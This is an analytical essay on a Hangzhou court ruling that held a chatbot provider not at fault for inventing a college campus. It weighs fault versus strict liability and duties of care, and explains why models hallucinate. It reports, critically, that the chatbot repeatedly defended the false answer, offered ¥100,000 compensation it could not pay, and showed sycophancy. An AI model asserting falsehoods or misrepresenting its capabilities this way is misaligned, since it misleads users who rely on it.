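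The classification therefore matters much more for other users. Suppose a chatbot recommends mixing two cleaning products, and the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. If the chatbot is a service, the injured user has to prove that the provider was careless. If it is a product, he has to prove that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous and that this caused his injury. The provider is then liable unless it proves one of the defences in Article 41.

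The same model can be treated as a service or as part of a product. Xu Wei of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law notes in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025) that product liability generally applies when a developer combines generative AI with a physical device, such as a humanoid robot, and the device causes harm. The maker of a robot that mixed the cleaning products itself would face strict liability, but if the same model only recommended the mixture on a phone, the provider would be liable under the Hangzhou court's approach only if it was at fault.

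The distinction is less arbitrary than it looks. A printed guidebook is a product, but people don't usually call a wrong address in it a product defect, because the reader can check the address and decide where to go. The reader's ability to check would have been a better reason for the court's result than the wording of the Interim Measures. This reason fits Liang's case well, since he rejected the false answer himself, but it fits the cleaning products less well, because a user may see no reason to check instructions that seem competent.

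### The policy argument

The court's last consideration, the burden on a young industry, is an argument about which rule would work better, and it should be judged on that basis. It does not help to define a product. Electric cars with automatic braking were new too, and their makers did not get a different definition.

Three points favour strict liability. A provider with millions of users can spread losses across them through its prices or through insurance, while one injured user has to bear the whole loss. The provider also knows the system best and is best placed to find cheap ways to make it safer. Finally, the evidence of carelessness is in the provider's test results and internal messages, which the user cannot see. Xu Wei has argued for strict liability for providers of generative AI, although in his 2025 article he also favours modest damages, at least where a model's output infringes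 someone's personality rights or intellectual property.

On the other side, Wang Liming, one of China's leading scholars of private law, supports fault liability for generative AI, as does Cheng Xiao. Wu takes the problem of evidence seriously but would keep the fault requirement and solve the problem with transparency duties and disclosure rules. Such rules would have to be strong, because a right to see the provider's documents is of limited use to a claimant who cannot afford an expert to read them.

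Presumed fault is a position in between, under which the provider has to prove that it was careful. Article 1165, paragraph 2, allows this where a statute provides for it. Xu records that two groups of Chinese legal experts have put versions of it into model AI laws, neither of which has legal force. One would presume fault for AI generally, and the other only for "critical" AI, keeping ordinary fault for everything else. Zhu Xiaofeng of the Central University of Finance and Economics proposes in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026) that where AI generates false personal information, courts should presume fault if the infringer is a processor of personal information and otherwise require the claimant to prove it. This would not have helped Liang, because his complaint concerned a college, not personal information.

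Xu Rongling, of an internet law institute in Hangzhou, objects to making liability depend on a system's risk grade at all. In *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025), Xu argues that this imports the EU's regulatory scheme into tort law and confuses the two. In Xu's view, tort liability should depend on the kind of right infringed, and administrative law should deal with most of the risk to the public. Xu concedes much the same facts that supporters of strict liability rely on, namely that AI can cause severe harm, that those responsible may well escape lawsuits, and that information about AI is expensive to obtain.

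Xiao Wan's published comments contain two arguments for fault-based liability. The better known is that heavy liability early in a technology's development may have a "chilling effect" and slow or even block innovation. Xiao gives no figures, and the court's summary contains none, so this remains a prediction. It is plausible for a free chatbot that answers questions on every subject, because its provider would bear an enormous number of small risks without charging for them.

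The other argument for fault liability is that it lets the law develop with the technology. Judges decide case by case whether a provider took enough care, gradually building a reasonable standard that they can raise as methods improve. Strict liability would not give them the same opportunity. But this only works if injured users sue and other providers can find out what the courts required. Liang's case was a poor start because the court had still not published its full judgment about six weeks after announcing it.

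Under fault liability, judges can also protect the industry when they set the provider's duty of care. Cheng quotes the Hangzhou courts' reasoning in the Ultraman case, which included the effect of liability on the industry among the factors that determine this duty. If judges use the industry's interests first to reject strict liability and then to set a low standard of care, they count the same consideration twice, to users' disadvantage both times.

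### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers can show what the choice of rule changes. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a year about university admissions, and 2% of the answers are false. Most of these 200,000 errors do no harm, but a few are expensive, and users lose an average of ¥20 per false answer, or ¥4 million a year. Assume for now that the law compensates this kind of loss and that every victim files a claim.

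The provider can make the model look up official admissions pages before it answers, which costs ¥1 million a year and halves the error rate to 1%. It can also hire people to check the answers, which costs another ¥3 million and reduces the rate to 0.5%. A court applying fault liability would require only the lookup, because it prevents ¥2 million of losses for ¥1 million, while the human checks prevent only another ¥1 million of losses for ¥3 million. In this example, a provider without the lookup has to pay for all the losses.

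| Precautions (amounts in ¥ million a year) | Cost of precautions | Users' losses | Provider's total under strict liability | Provider's total under fault liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lookup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lookup and human checks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Under both rules, the provider does best by buying the lookup but not the human checks. The rules differ in who bears the remaining ¥2 million. Under strict liability the provider pays it and could recover it by charging ¥0.20 a question, while under fault liability the unlucky users pay.

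That ¥2 million can still affect whether the service exists. If the provider earns ¥2 million a year from these questions before paying for precautions and damages, it makes ¥1 million under fault liability and loses ¥1 million under strict liability. Unless it can charge more, it will stop answering questions about admissions, which is a simple example of the chilling effect. Whether that is bad depends on how much the answers are worth to users beyond what they pay. If that value is ¥10 million, withdrawing the service destroys much more value than it saves. If it is less than ¥1 million, the service costs more than it is worth and should close.

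The result also depends on the court knowing which precautions are available. Suppose the provider's engineers think of an extra filter that costs ¥200,000, lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.8% and prevents ¥400,000 of losses. Under strict liability, the provider installs it and saves a net ¥200,000. Under fault liability, the provider has no financial reason to install it if no judge or claimant has heard of it. This is why the argument that the provider knows its system best matters in practice.

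The least realistic assumption is that every victim claims. Xu Wei describes infringement by generative AI as many tiny wrongs, in which each victim loses little and only a small proportion sue. If victims recover only 10% of their losses, a provider that takes no precautions pays ¥400,000, which is less than the lookup costs, so it will not buy the lookup under either strict liability or fault liability. Xu concludes that damages alone cannot prevent such harm and that regulators must also impose penalties.

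Between these extremes, either rule can work better. If victims recover 40% of their losses under both rules, only fault liability makes the lookup worth buying. Under fault liability, the provider pays ¥1.6 million without the lookup and ¥1 million with it, because the lookup frees it from all liability. Under strict liability, it would pay ¥1.6 million without the lookup and ¥1.8 million with it. But the recovery rates may differ, since claimants should win more often when they do not have to prove carelessness. If they recover 60% under strict liability and only 10% under fault liability, only strict liability makes the lookup worth buying, because the provider would pay ¥2.4 million under that rule without the lookup and ¥2.2 million with it.

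So the case for fault liability depends heavily on whether ordinary users can prove fault. The Hangzhou court's summary does not discuss this, although the difficulty of proving fault is one of the strongest reasons to treat a chatbot as a product.

### Whether the legislature will decide

The court had to classify a chatbot under a definition of "product" that the legislature wrote in 1993. China's market regulator published a draft revision of the Product Quality Law for comment in October 2023, but it had not become law when Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) appeared. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 (*全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*, 2026) does not list a revision of that law. It includes the healthy development of AI only as a subject for research and drafting, with no date for a vote. Dai and colleagues expect policymakers to explore whether product liability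 should apply to AI. For now, the courts are deciding whether AI is a product or a service, and the Supreme People's Court addressed both fault and AI products in its opinions of September 2026.

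## What care did the company owe over the accuracy of its answers?

Because the court had chosen fault liability, Liang could win only if the company had taken less care than the law required. No Chinese statute specifies how accurate a chatbot must be, so the judges set the standard themselves. They used dynamic systems theory (动态系统论), under which a court weighs several factors together instead of applying one fixed test, and arrived at three duties. A provider must screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's common techniques for making answers more accurate.

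### Dynamic systems theory

In tort law, one missing element usually defeats a claim, however strong the others are. Dynamic systems theory instead treats the relevant considerations as matters of degree and lets a strong one make up for a weak one. The Austrian jurist Walter Wilburg presented the idea in November 1950, in his inaugural lecture as rector of the University of Graz. According to Xie Gen and Ban Tianke (2017), in *被误解和被高估的动态体系论*, a critical study of how Chinese scholars took up the theory, Wilburg thought it too rigid to deduce every result from legal concepts and too arbitrary to let judges decide each case as they saw fit.

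Suppose a court scores an activity's danger and the defendant's carelessness from 0 to 10 each, and awards damages when the scores total at least 10. If the danger is 8, a small lapse scoring 2 is enough, but if the danger is 3, the lapse must score at least 7. No court uses such numbers, but without a threshold, judges know only that more danger requires more care, not whether a particular defendant has to pay.

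Xie and Ban therefore insist that judges be limited to a settled list of factors and reason from benchmark results supplied by legislation or earlier cases. They think most Chinese supporters of the theory have welcomed its flexibility but neglected the benchmarks. They concede that benchmarks are scarce and that Wilburg himself was willing to accept new factors. As early as 1951, the German jurist Esser objected that such a method would make people's legal protection depend on the individual judge.

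The theory reached Chinese private law at the start of this century through a translated Japanese article. It gained influence with the *Principles of European Tort Law*, model rules drafted by a group of scholars, which use the method to define the duty of care. Article 998 of the 2020 Civil Code covers liability for infringing personality rights. For rights other than life, body and health, it directs courts to consider factors such as the parties' occupations, the degree of fault, and the purpose, manner and consequences of the conduct. Wang Liming (2020), in *民法典人格权编中动态系统论的采纳与运用*, regards this as an adoption of the theory. Zhu Xiaofeng disagrees in *論人格權侵權責任認定中的構成要件與利益權衡*, arguing that the Code kept fixed elements for some personality rights and allows open weighing only for the rest.

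Article 998 did not cover Liang's claim, which was for pure economic loss, not injury to a personality right. The court borrowed the article's weighing method and applied it under the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165. That is defensible, since "reasonable care" has always involved some weighing, but it means no statutory list of factors constrained the judges.

The court used the theory because it considered that the duty of care needs a framework that can adjust, since generative AI is developing fast and people use it for almost everything. Xie and Ban point out that "dynamic" in Wilburg's theory describes how factors interact at one moment, not change over time. The court seems to have meant both. This need not be a mistake, because the state of the technology can be one of the factors, and a precaution that was experimental in 2023 may be basic by 2026.

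The published accounts of the judgment list several considerations, including the stage of the technology, the type of service and the interests at stake, but not how much weight each one carries. Under the ruling, a company whose general-purpose app displays notices in several places and uses common techniques is not at fault for a false answer about a campus. Later courts can reason from that example of sufficient care, but they still have to decide how much care is the minimum.

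### The three duties

The table combines the accounts in 浙江法治报, the King & Wood Mallesons note and the report by 黎.

| Duty | What the court required | What it found in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Screen prohibited content | Strict review for "toxic", harmful and illegal information | The false information about the campus was not of this kind |
| Warn users | Explain the service's limits, display the notice prominently, and give a direct and immediate warning in particular settings where major interests are at stake | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places in the interface |
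| Improve accuracy | Use technical measures common in the industry | Retrieval-augmented generation, several layers of safeguards, and a completed security filing and assessment |

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them instead of relying only on what the model learned in training.

Cheng Xiao, in his comment on the case in 浙江法治报, explains the difference between these duties with a distinction from the law of obligations. A duty of result requires a particular outcome, as when a courier has to deliver a parcel, while a duty of means requires proper efforts, as when a lawyer has to argue a case competently but does not have to win it. Cheng says providers owe a duty of result over prohibited content, so they are at fault as soon as it appears. He says they owe only a duty of means over accuracy, and that courts should decide what efforts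 were reasonable in light of the available technology, the effect of the content and other factors.

### When does a false answer become prohibited content?

If Cheng's comment is right, a user who can describe a false answer as prohibited content doesn't have to show that the provider neglected some precaution, because the content itself is proof of fault. This comes close to strict liability, which the court had just rejected.

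Cheng's paper on AI and defamation, published less than two months after the comment, is hard to reconcile with it. In the paper, he classifies providers' statutory duties in general, including the duty to review content, as duties of means. He reasons that a duty of result belongs with strict liability and a duty of means with fault liability, and that fault liability governs generative AI. On this view, a provider that has done what the law requires is not in breach merely because its system still produces false content. The paper's position fits better with the court's choice of fault liability, but the comment may better describe how strictly the court meant to treat illegal content.

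Chinese regulators do not demand perfection on prohibited content either. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 safety risks, from inciting subversion to infringing privacy. In tests on at least 1,000 questions, 90% of a model's answers must be free of all of them. Users should see such content less often than the test results suggest, because the questions are written to cover those risks and the testers examine the model's raw output, before any filter in the finished app. But a court that treated each such output as automatic proof of fault would apply a far stricter rule than the regulators do.

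The boundary of the category is also uncertain. The Interim Measures prohibit "false and harmful information", and the national standard lists spreading it as a risk. An invented campus is false and could harm an applicant who believed in it, but the court held that the answer was inaccurate without being toxic, harmful or illegal. This must be right as a general approach, because otherwise the strict duty would cover every error that caused harm, leaving the lighter duty over accuracy to cover only errors that hurt nobody. It leaves open what more a false statement needs to count as harmful, though a fabricated earthquake warning would presumably qualify.

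The court was strict about prohibited content, but 黎 reports that it found no general duty for providers to review what their systems generate. The King & Wood Mallesons note explains that a general-purpose chatbot receives an enormous number of unpredictable questions about every field of knowledge, and the company was not technically able to check the accuracy of each answer before the user saw it.

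### Article 4(5) and the duty to improve accuracy

Article 4(5) of the Interim Measures is the legal basis for treating accuracy as a duty of means. It requires a provider to improve accuracy but not to eliminate errors.

The drafting history supports this reading. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) translates the version that the regulators published in April 2023. That draft required generated content to be accurate, and required providers to be able to ensure the truth and accuracy of their training data. The regulators dropped this duty of result from the final version, which requires providers only to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of both.

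The English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also begins Article 4(5) with "Based on service types and characteristics". This phrase is the best support in the Measures for a sliding standard of care, because it makes what counts as an effective measure depend on the service. The providers of a homework helper and a drug-information service can therefore have different duties under the same provision.

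The court required the company to take measures common in the industry, which should bring reliability up to the market average. It probably used "average" to mean the ordinary standard of a competent provider. Taken literally, the word would make a large share of providers negligent at any time, which the court can hardly have meant.

Xiao Wan, the Hangzhou judge, described a slightly stricter standard to Xinhua. She asked whether the developer had used measures that were both common in the industry and proven effective. The second condition matters because Article 4(5) requires measures to be effective, whether or not they are common. If every provider adopted the same ineffective filter, they would all meet the standard in the court's summary but not Xiao's.

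The security filing does little to show whether the company met either version. When Liang asked his question, the basic technical document for filings was National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). It required providers to use technical measures to reduce errors but set no maximum error rate. The later national standard is similar. For accuracy, it calls for a check that the provider's technical plan contains such measures, whereas for prohibited content it prescribes a test with a pass mark. A completed filing therefore shows that a company has been through the regulators' safety process, which is relevant to the duty to screen prohibited content, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot's answers about universities were as reliable as they should have been.

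Retrieval is better evidence of care because it addresses false answers directly, but the published accounts establish only that the company used it. They don't explain whether the app looked anything up before it answered Liang, or why it missed information that he later found on the university's official website. A court assessing the care taken over a particular answer should at least ask whether retrieval was switched on.

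In his paper, Cheng argues that courts should treat a provider differently depending on whether the user has turned on web search. If search is off, courts should take into account how hard it is to prevent hallucinations with existing technology. If search is on, he compares the provider to someone who republishes information from others and must make reasonable checks. In his view, the provider meets this duty if the answer cites real, working web pages that support it, even if the pages themselves are wrong. The provider is negligent if the answer cites pages that do not exist or makes assertions found nowhere on the accessible internet.

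This test might have led to a different finding on fault in Liang's case. If search was on and no web page mentioned the campus, Cheng's approach would suggest negligence, but not if the error came from an outdated or carelessly written page. The test is awkward because it puts a heavier duty on a company that adds a search function than on one that offers its model without search. Courts can avoid this problem by also asking, as they should, whether it was reasonable to offer the service without search at all.

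### Did a university application call for its own warning?

The company's notices clearly met the basic part of the duty to warn. The 2024 technical document already required providers to disclose the limits of their service on the homepage, in the service agreement or in other places users could easily see. On this point, the court added little to what regulators expected of all providers.

The requirement to give an immediate warning in particular settings is new, and the two best accounts of the judgment differ on when it applies. The warning is necessary where "major interests" are at stake, according to 浙江法治报, but according to the King & Wood Mallesons note, it applies to professional queries involving personal or property safety. Choosing a university may well be a major interest, though it does not endanger anyone's safety.

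There is a good argument that answers about university admissions call for a specific warning. Chinese school-leavers usually submit their choices once a year, within a few days, after an exam they have spent years preparing for. A bad choice can mean losing a place or a year. The need is also predictable, because providers know that many admissions questions will arrive in late June. A provider could display one sentence beside each answer, telling applicants to check the university's own admissions page before submitting their choices. This would cost almost nothing and be more useful than a permanent notice about all content, because it would tell users what to check and where.

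On the other hand, people ask general chatbots about jobs, marriages, leases and lawsuits, and these can all involve major interests. If each of these topics triggered a warning, users would see warnings constantly and might stop reading them. Liang's question was also a simple factual one. A user can check within minutes whether a university has a campus in a certain town, while someone with chest pain cannot check a diagnosis. This suggests that courts should consider how hard an answer is to verify as well as how much depends on it.

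The published accounts mention no special warning for admissions questions, yet the court found that the company had done enough. The judges may have read the category of matters of major interest narrowly, as the law firm's version suggests, or they may have considered the notice in the interface sufficient. A clear explanation would have been valuable, since this part of the duty came closest to helping Liang. An application for admission looks like a matter of major interest, and the court could reasonably have required a short warning specific to admissions. The lack of such a warning made little difference to Liang, who had already realised that the answer was wrong.

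His conversation also showed a weakness of permanent notices. The caution on the page stayed the same while the chatbot gave one false assurance after another. A user who sees a faint, general caution beside a confident, specific answer may well believe the answer. If a warning is meant to prevent undue reliance, as the court held, it arguably needs to be strongest when a user disputes a fact and the model repeats it.

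### Does the standard let the industry judge itself?

A notice is easy to add, and every provider can copy the wording that the Hangzhou court accepted. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Xinhua that it would be neither realistic nor reasonable to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate, but that they should not use the technology's limits as an excuse. The court's approach partly guards against such excuses by separating the duty to improve accuracy from the duty to warn, so a company that builds its model carelessly is still at fault even if its notice is perfect.

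The safeguard works only if the duty to improve accuracy is demanding. If a provider can satisfy that duty by doing what its competitors do, and the duty to warn by displaying the same warnings, only providers that lag behind the rest will be liable for inaccurate answers. Companies are likely to respond as Liang of Gowling WLG advises, by keeping records ready for litigation, including incident logs and dated versions of their on-screen warnings. Such records are useful, but proving that a company followed a procedure doesn't prove that the procedure was good enough.

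The classic objection to judging care by common practice comes from an American shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into port. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. He reasoned that an entire trade may be slow to adopt a useful and available device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

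Suppose every chatbot provider leaves web search off by default to save computing costs, although switching it on automatically for admissions questions would prevent many errors for little money. A court that looks only at common practice would have to find that no provider was negligent. Hand would also have considered whether the providers should have switched it on.

The comparison has limits. A radio was a simple device with an obvious benefit, and some tugs that carried one had reached shelter. A new technique for reducing hallucinations may have benefits that are hard to measure, and it may slow the chatbot or make it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. Judges who learn about an error years later can easily imagine a precaution that would have caught it. Common practice at least gives them evidence of what competent engineers considered worthwhile. This makes it a good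 starting point, but it may reflect competitors' shared interest in saving money as well as sound technical judgment.

Courts in Hangzhou already have the means to go further. The Ultraman ruling, as Cheng quotes it, also directs judges to consider the nature of the service, the state of the technology, the measures available and their effect, and the feasibility and cost of alternative designs that would avoid the harm. It then refers to a reasonable provider in the same industry, which is not at fault if it proves either that it could hardly have noticed the problem with ordinary attention or that it took the necessary measures available at the time. A claimant could use the alternative-design factor to make Hand's argument. The claimant would have to identify the missing precaution, show roughly what it would have cost and explain how it would have prevented the error.

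Dynamic systems theory could be most useful here. It would treat common practice as one factor, which a cheap and effective alternative would outweigh. In the published reasoning on Liang's claim, though, common practice seems to have been decisive. Nothing in the accounts suggests that he proposed a specific alternative, and the court can hardly be faulted for not devising one itself.

### Medicine, counselling and companionship

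The court indicated that the ordinary level of care would not always be enough. According to the King & Wood Mallesons note, a service that extends into specialised fields involving life, safety or mental health, such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, must meet higher technical requirements and provide special protection. These remarks did not affect the result, because Liang's app mainly wrote text and looked up information. The accounts do not list the extra measures.

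National Technical Committee 260 had already required protection appropriate to the risk in the first two fields, medical information and psychological counselling, as well as in financial information, automatic control and critical infrastructure, but its list did not include emotional companionship. A companion app can harm a user without making a factual error, for example by encouraging dependence, so techniques for improving accuracy address only part of the problem. China has since issued separate interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, call them the country's first dedicated rules on the subject, but criticise how they identify vulnerable users and propose taking a person's mental state into account.

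To see what the higher level might mean, suppose a medical app makes the same kind of mistake as Liang's chatbot. A woman whose father shows signs of a stroke asks the app which campus of a university hospital has an emergency department, and it names a campus that does not exist.

**Prohibited content.** A wrong answer would probably not breach the duty to screen out prohibited content merely by being wrong. The national standard treats serious inaccuracy as a safety risk in medical services, but not in ordinary chatbots. Even so, its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" leaves out that risk, along with unhelpful answers in the same sensitive services, and focuses on the other 29. One of those is endangering people's physical or mental health. A lethal drug dose would fit that description more easily than an invented address, although in an emergency the delay caused by a wrong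 address could be just as dangerous. The standard does not bind a court deciding damages, so the woman could still argue that the wrong answer breached the duty.

The notices that protected the company in Liang's case would not be enough here. Because the question concerns personal safety, both versions of the court's test require a direct warning at the time of the answer. The warning should tell the user to call the emergency number and not to set off relying on the app's directions. A sentence on the welcome page does not meet this requirement, since she may have seen it months earlier.

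Retrieval and general safeguards at the market average would not meet the higher technical requirement. A careful provider could restrict answers about emergency departments to an official register of hospitals, and have the app decline to name any site not on it. This is practical because hospitals are few and their locations rarely change. A provider that had taken neither step would probably be at fault, though the woman would still have to prove harm and causation.

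The result is less certain if she puts the same question to a general-purpose chatbot. In the law firm's account, the special warning depends on the query, but the higher technical requirements depend on whether the service extends into a specialised field. A provider might therefore owe her the warning but only average accuracy. That would be generous to companies that know how people use their chatbots. Xinhua mentions users who complained that relying on AI for medical advice had delayed their treatment, and such users do not necessarily turn to a medical app first. Article 4(5) refers to a service's characteristics, and the number of medical questions a chatbot answers is surely one of them.

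## Could the company have prevented the false answer?

The court's finding of reasonable care depended on three factual claims about technology: that developers cannot yet eliminate hallucinations, that a provider cannot check every answer before the user sees it, and that notices and retrieval are therefore sensible precautions. Research since June 2025 supports some of these claims better than others.

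Nobody has published an examination of the company's model or its logs of the conversation, so research can explain how this type of behaviour arises but not what went wrong in Liang's case.

### Why a model invents a campus

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns which words are likely to follow others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

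Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of valid and false statements and uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, at a rate of at least

2 × (rate of sorting errors) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ, which is usually small at this stage, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. If the model wrongly sorts 10% of statements, there is one true answer for every 100 plausible false ones, and δ is 0.01, then at least 18% of what it writes is false.

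Models are good at sorting correct text from incorrect text when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern, so a model can learn them only from texts that mention them. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The campuses of a vocational college in Yunnan may appear in very few documents, while those of a famous university appear in thousands. A model can still generate a fluent answer about the college because it has learned what answers about campuses usually look like.

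Developers then train the model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this by rewarding guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question about a campus correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of nine points, the same guess would earn −6 on average, so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

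The mathematics of the first stage is solid. The explanation of the second is plausible but less certain, because the paper includes no test of how much hallucinations fall when a model is retrained under the new scoring.

### Why it defends the campus, offers money and then gives way

A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once the conversation contains a confident statement that the campus exists, another statement supporting it follows naturally. Researchers call this snowballing, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the causes of hallucination that earlier studies identified.

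As far as the published accounts show, Liang's first corrections contained no evidence. A good chatbot should not abandon a correct answer just because a user calls it a liar. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on current Australian clinical policy, challenged correct answers with a single line. Most models kept their answers, but one gave way on 20% of the challenged items. The benchmark's own software cannot reproduce these figures. Holding firm is only useful if a model does it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and a firm model that cannot tell a real campus from an invented one will also defend the invented one.

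The offer of ¥100,000 probably came from the same process. People who are sure of themselves in an argument offer bets, and companies answering complaints offer compensation, so training text contains many examples of both. The model could generate such an offer without having any means of paying it.

The offer was also a false statement about what the service could do, and developers can test for this kind of error separately. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model was a third as likely as its predecessor to misrepresent its own capabilities. The error rate on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The company did not need to look anything up to know that it never pays users for wrong answers, so it could have blocked the promise much more easily than the false answer about the campus.

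When Liang supplied the college's official admissions information, the conversation contained text that directly contradicted the earlier answer, so conceding the error became the more likely continuation. Models also tend towards sycophancy, which Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, describe as flattering users and agreeing with them even when the users are wrong. A concession is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the documents properly, although this one was correct. The advice to sue was also a plausible continuation, since people with a grievance against an internet company in Hangzhou do sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

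### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model at the start what Liang gave it at the end. For a question about a college's campuses, it works roughly as follows:

1. The app decides whether to search, unless the user or the provider has already fixed that setting.
2. It turns the question into a query, such as the college's name and "campus address".
3. A search engine or a stored index returns pages, and the app selects the passages that match best.
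4. The app puts those passages in front of the model together with the question, and the model generates an answer from both.

Retrieval can fail because the app does not search, finds nothing, or finds the wrong page, such as an old brochure or the site of a college with a similar name. Even when the app finds the right page, the model can still generate an answer that the page does not support.

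*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) measured how often commercial models search when they should. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, probably too recent to be in the models' training text, and 200 about common knowledge. Every question included the option "not enough information". The table gives results on the news questions for three of the five models, because the researchers could not reliably interpret how the other two behaved with search. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's figures for correct answers and abstentions.

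| Model | Correct without search | Wrong without search | Correct with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 7% | 83% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 18% | 42% | 11% |

Mistral Small did badly because it searched on only 39 of 191 questions. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly. The comparison with GPT-5 mini is not quite fair, because Mistral's instructions discouraged unnecessary searches and a programming mistake left that sentence out of GPT-5 mini's. But providers also choose such instructions, and searches cost money.

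GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were also better at deciding whether to search when a question contained a year or a word such as "recent". A question about where a college has its campuses may contain neither, so an app might treat it as general knowledge and answer without searching.

Finding the wrong page was less of a problem than expected in *AusClinBench*. The benchmark deliberately included questions about rules for which the easiest answer to find online was foreign or out of date, and its designers expected web search to make models worse on them. In July 2026, search instead improved all ten models, bringing their overall accuracy to between 84% and 95%. Every model still got at least one answer in twenty wrong, on a subject where errors can be dangerous.

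How well a system uses the page depends heavily on the model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested combinations of search methods and models on legal questions. One system built on Llama3-8B, a small open model, had a hallucination rate of 46.6% on general research questions about the EU's data protection law, while GPT-5 systems reached 0% in several settings. A court that knows only that a company uses retrieval therefore knows very little about how reliable its answers are.

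In Liang's conversation, the chatbot's output changed once it had the official information, so the model could apparently use the right page when it had one. This suggests that the app had not searched or had not found the page, and that a better search would have prevented the error. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model may have changed its output in response to the user's anger.

### How often models were wrong in 2025 and 2026

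The University of Hong Kong's business school published its comparison of 37 models in September 2025, less than three months after Liang's conversation, so it fairly represents the technology of the time. The researchers tested the models in Chinese. Some questions asked for precise information, such as the weekday of a past Spring Festival. Others contained false premises, such as a request for an alternative to the iPhone the user had owned in 2000, seven years before the first iPhone. A separate set tested whether models followed instructions and stayed faithful to a given text.

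The factual scores ranged from 19 to 73 out of 100, with a median of 47. The best Chinese model on facts, a version of ByteDance's Doubao, scored 60. On the separate instruction and text questions, no model scored below 56 and three scored 100. The researchers chose questions that models tend to get wrong, so the scores don't measure error rates in everyday use. But they show that factual errors were a general weakness of the industry in mid-2025, which supports the Hangzhou court's view that one wrong answer did not prove carelessness.

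Error rates were lower in everyday use, but still high. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers answers to real users' questions when the model could browse the web. GPT-4o made at least one major factual error in 20.6% of its answers and o3 in 22.0%. People were using both models when Liang asked his question. For gpt-5-thinking, from the next generation of models, the figure was 4.8%, about three quarters lower.

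Newer models also decline to answer more often, and for someone choosing a college, "unsure" is much better than an invented campus. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an undated third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Those facts are a reasonable stand-in for obscure local ones like the campuses of a small college. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and gave "unsure" for 55.2%.

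A model with a low average error rate can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times, without search or other tools. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which is 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

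Most of these questions involve images and none resembles Liang's, so the figures do not predict errors about colleges. The same arithmetic applies to questions about colleges, though. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 16 answers in a row will all be right only about 85% of the time. A provider that tries a question once before release and gets a correct answer has learned little about the answers its next thousand users will get. Kelly and colleagues also found that in most of the groups where a leading model failed, only one variant of the question caused trouble. The same chatbot could therefore name the right campuses for one applicant and invent one for another who worded the question differently.

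### Could the company have checked every answer?

Human reviewers cannot check everything a chatbot writes, as the court accepted. But a provider can have a second model pick out the factual claims in an answer, search for evidence and hold back claims that the evidence contradicts.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well five models from the Qwen3 family detect, locate and correct hallucinations. Web search improved performance on all three tasks, though strong models gained little. Weak models gained more but could still do worse than the strongest models without search. The paper attributes these limits to incomplete or badly matched search results and to the models' limited ability to use them. An automatic checker can therefore fail in the same ways as retrieval.

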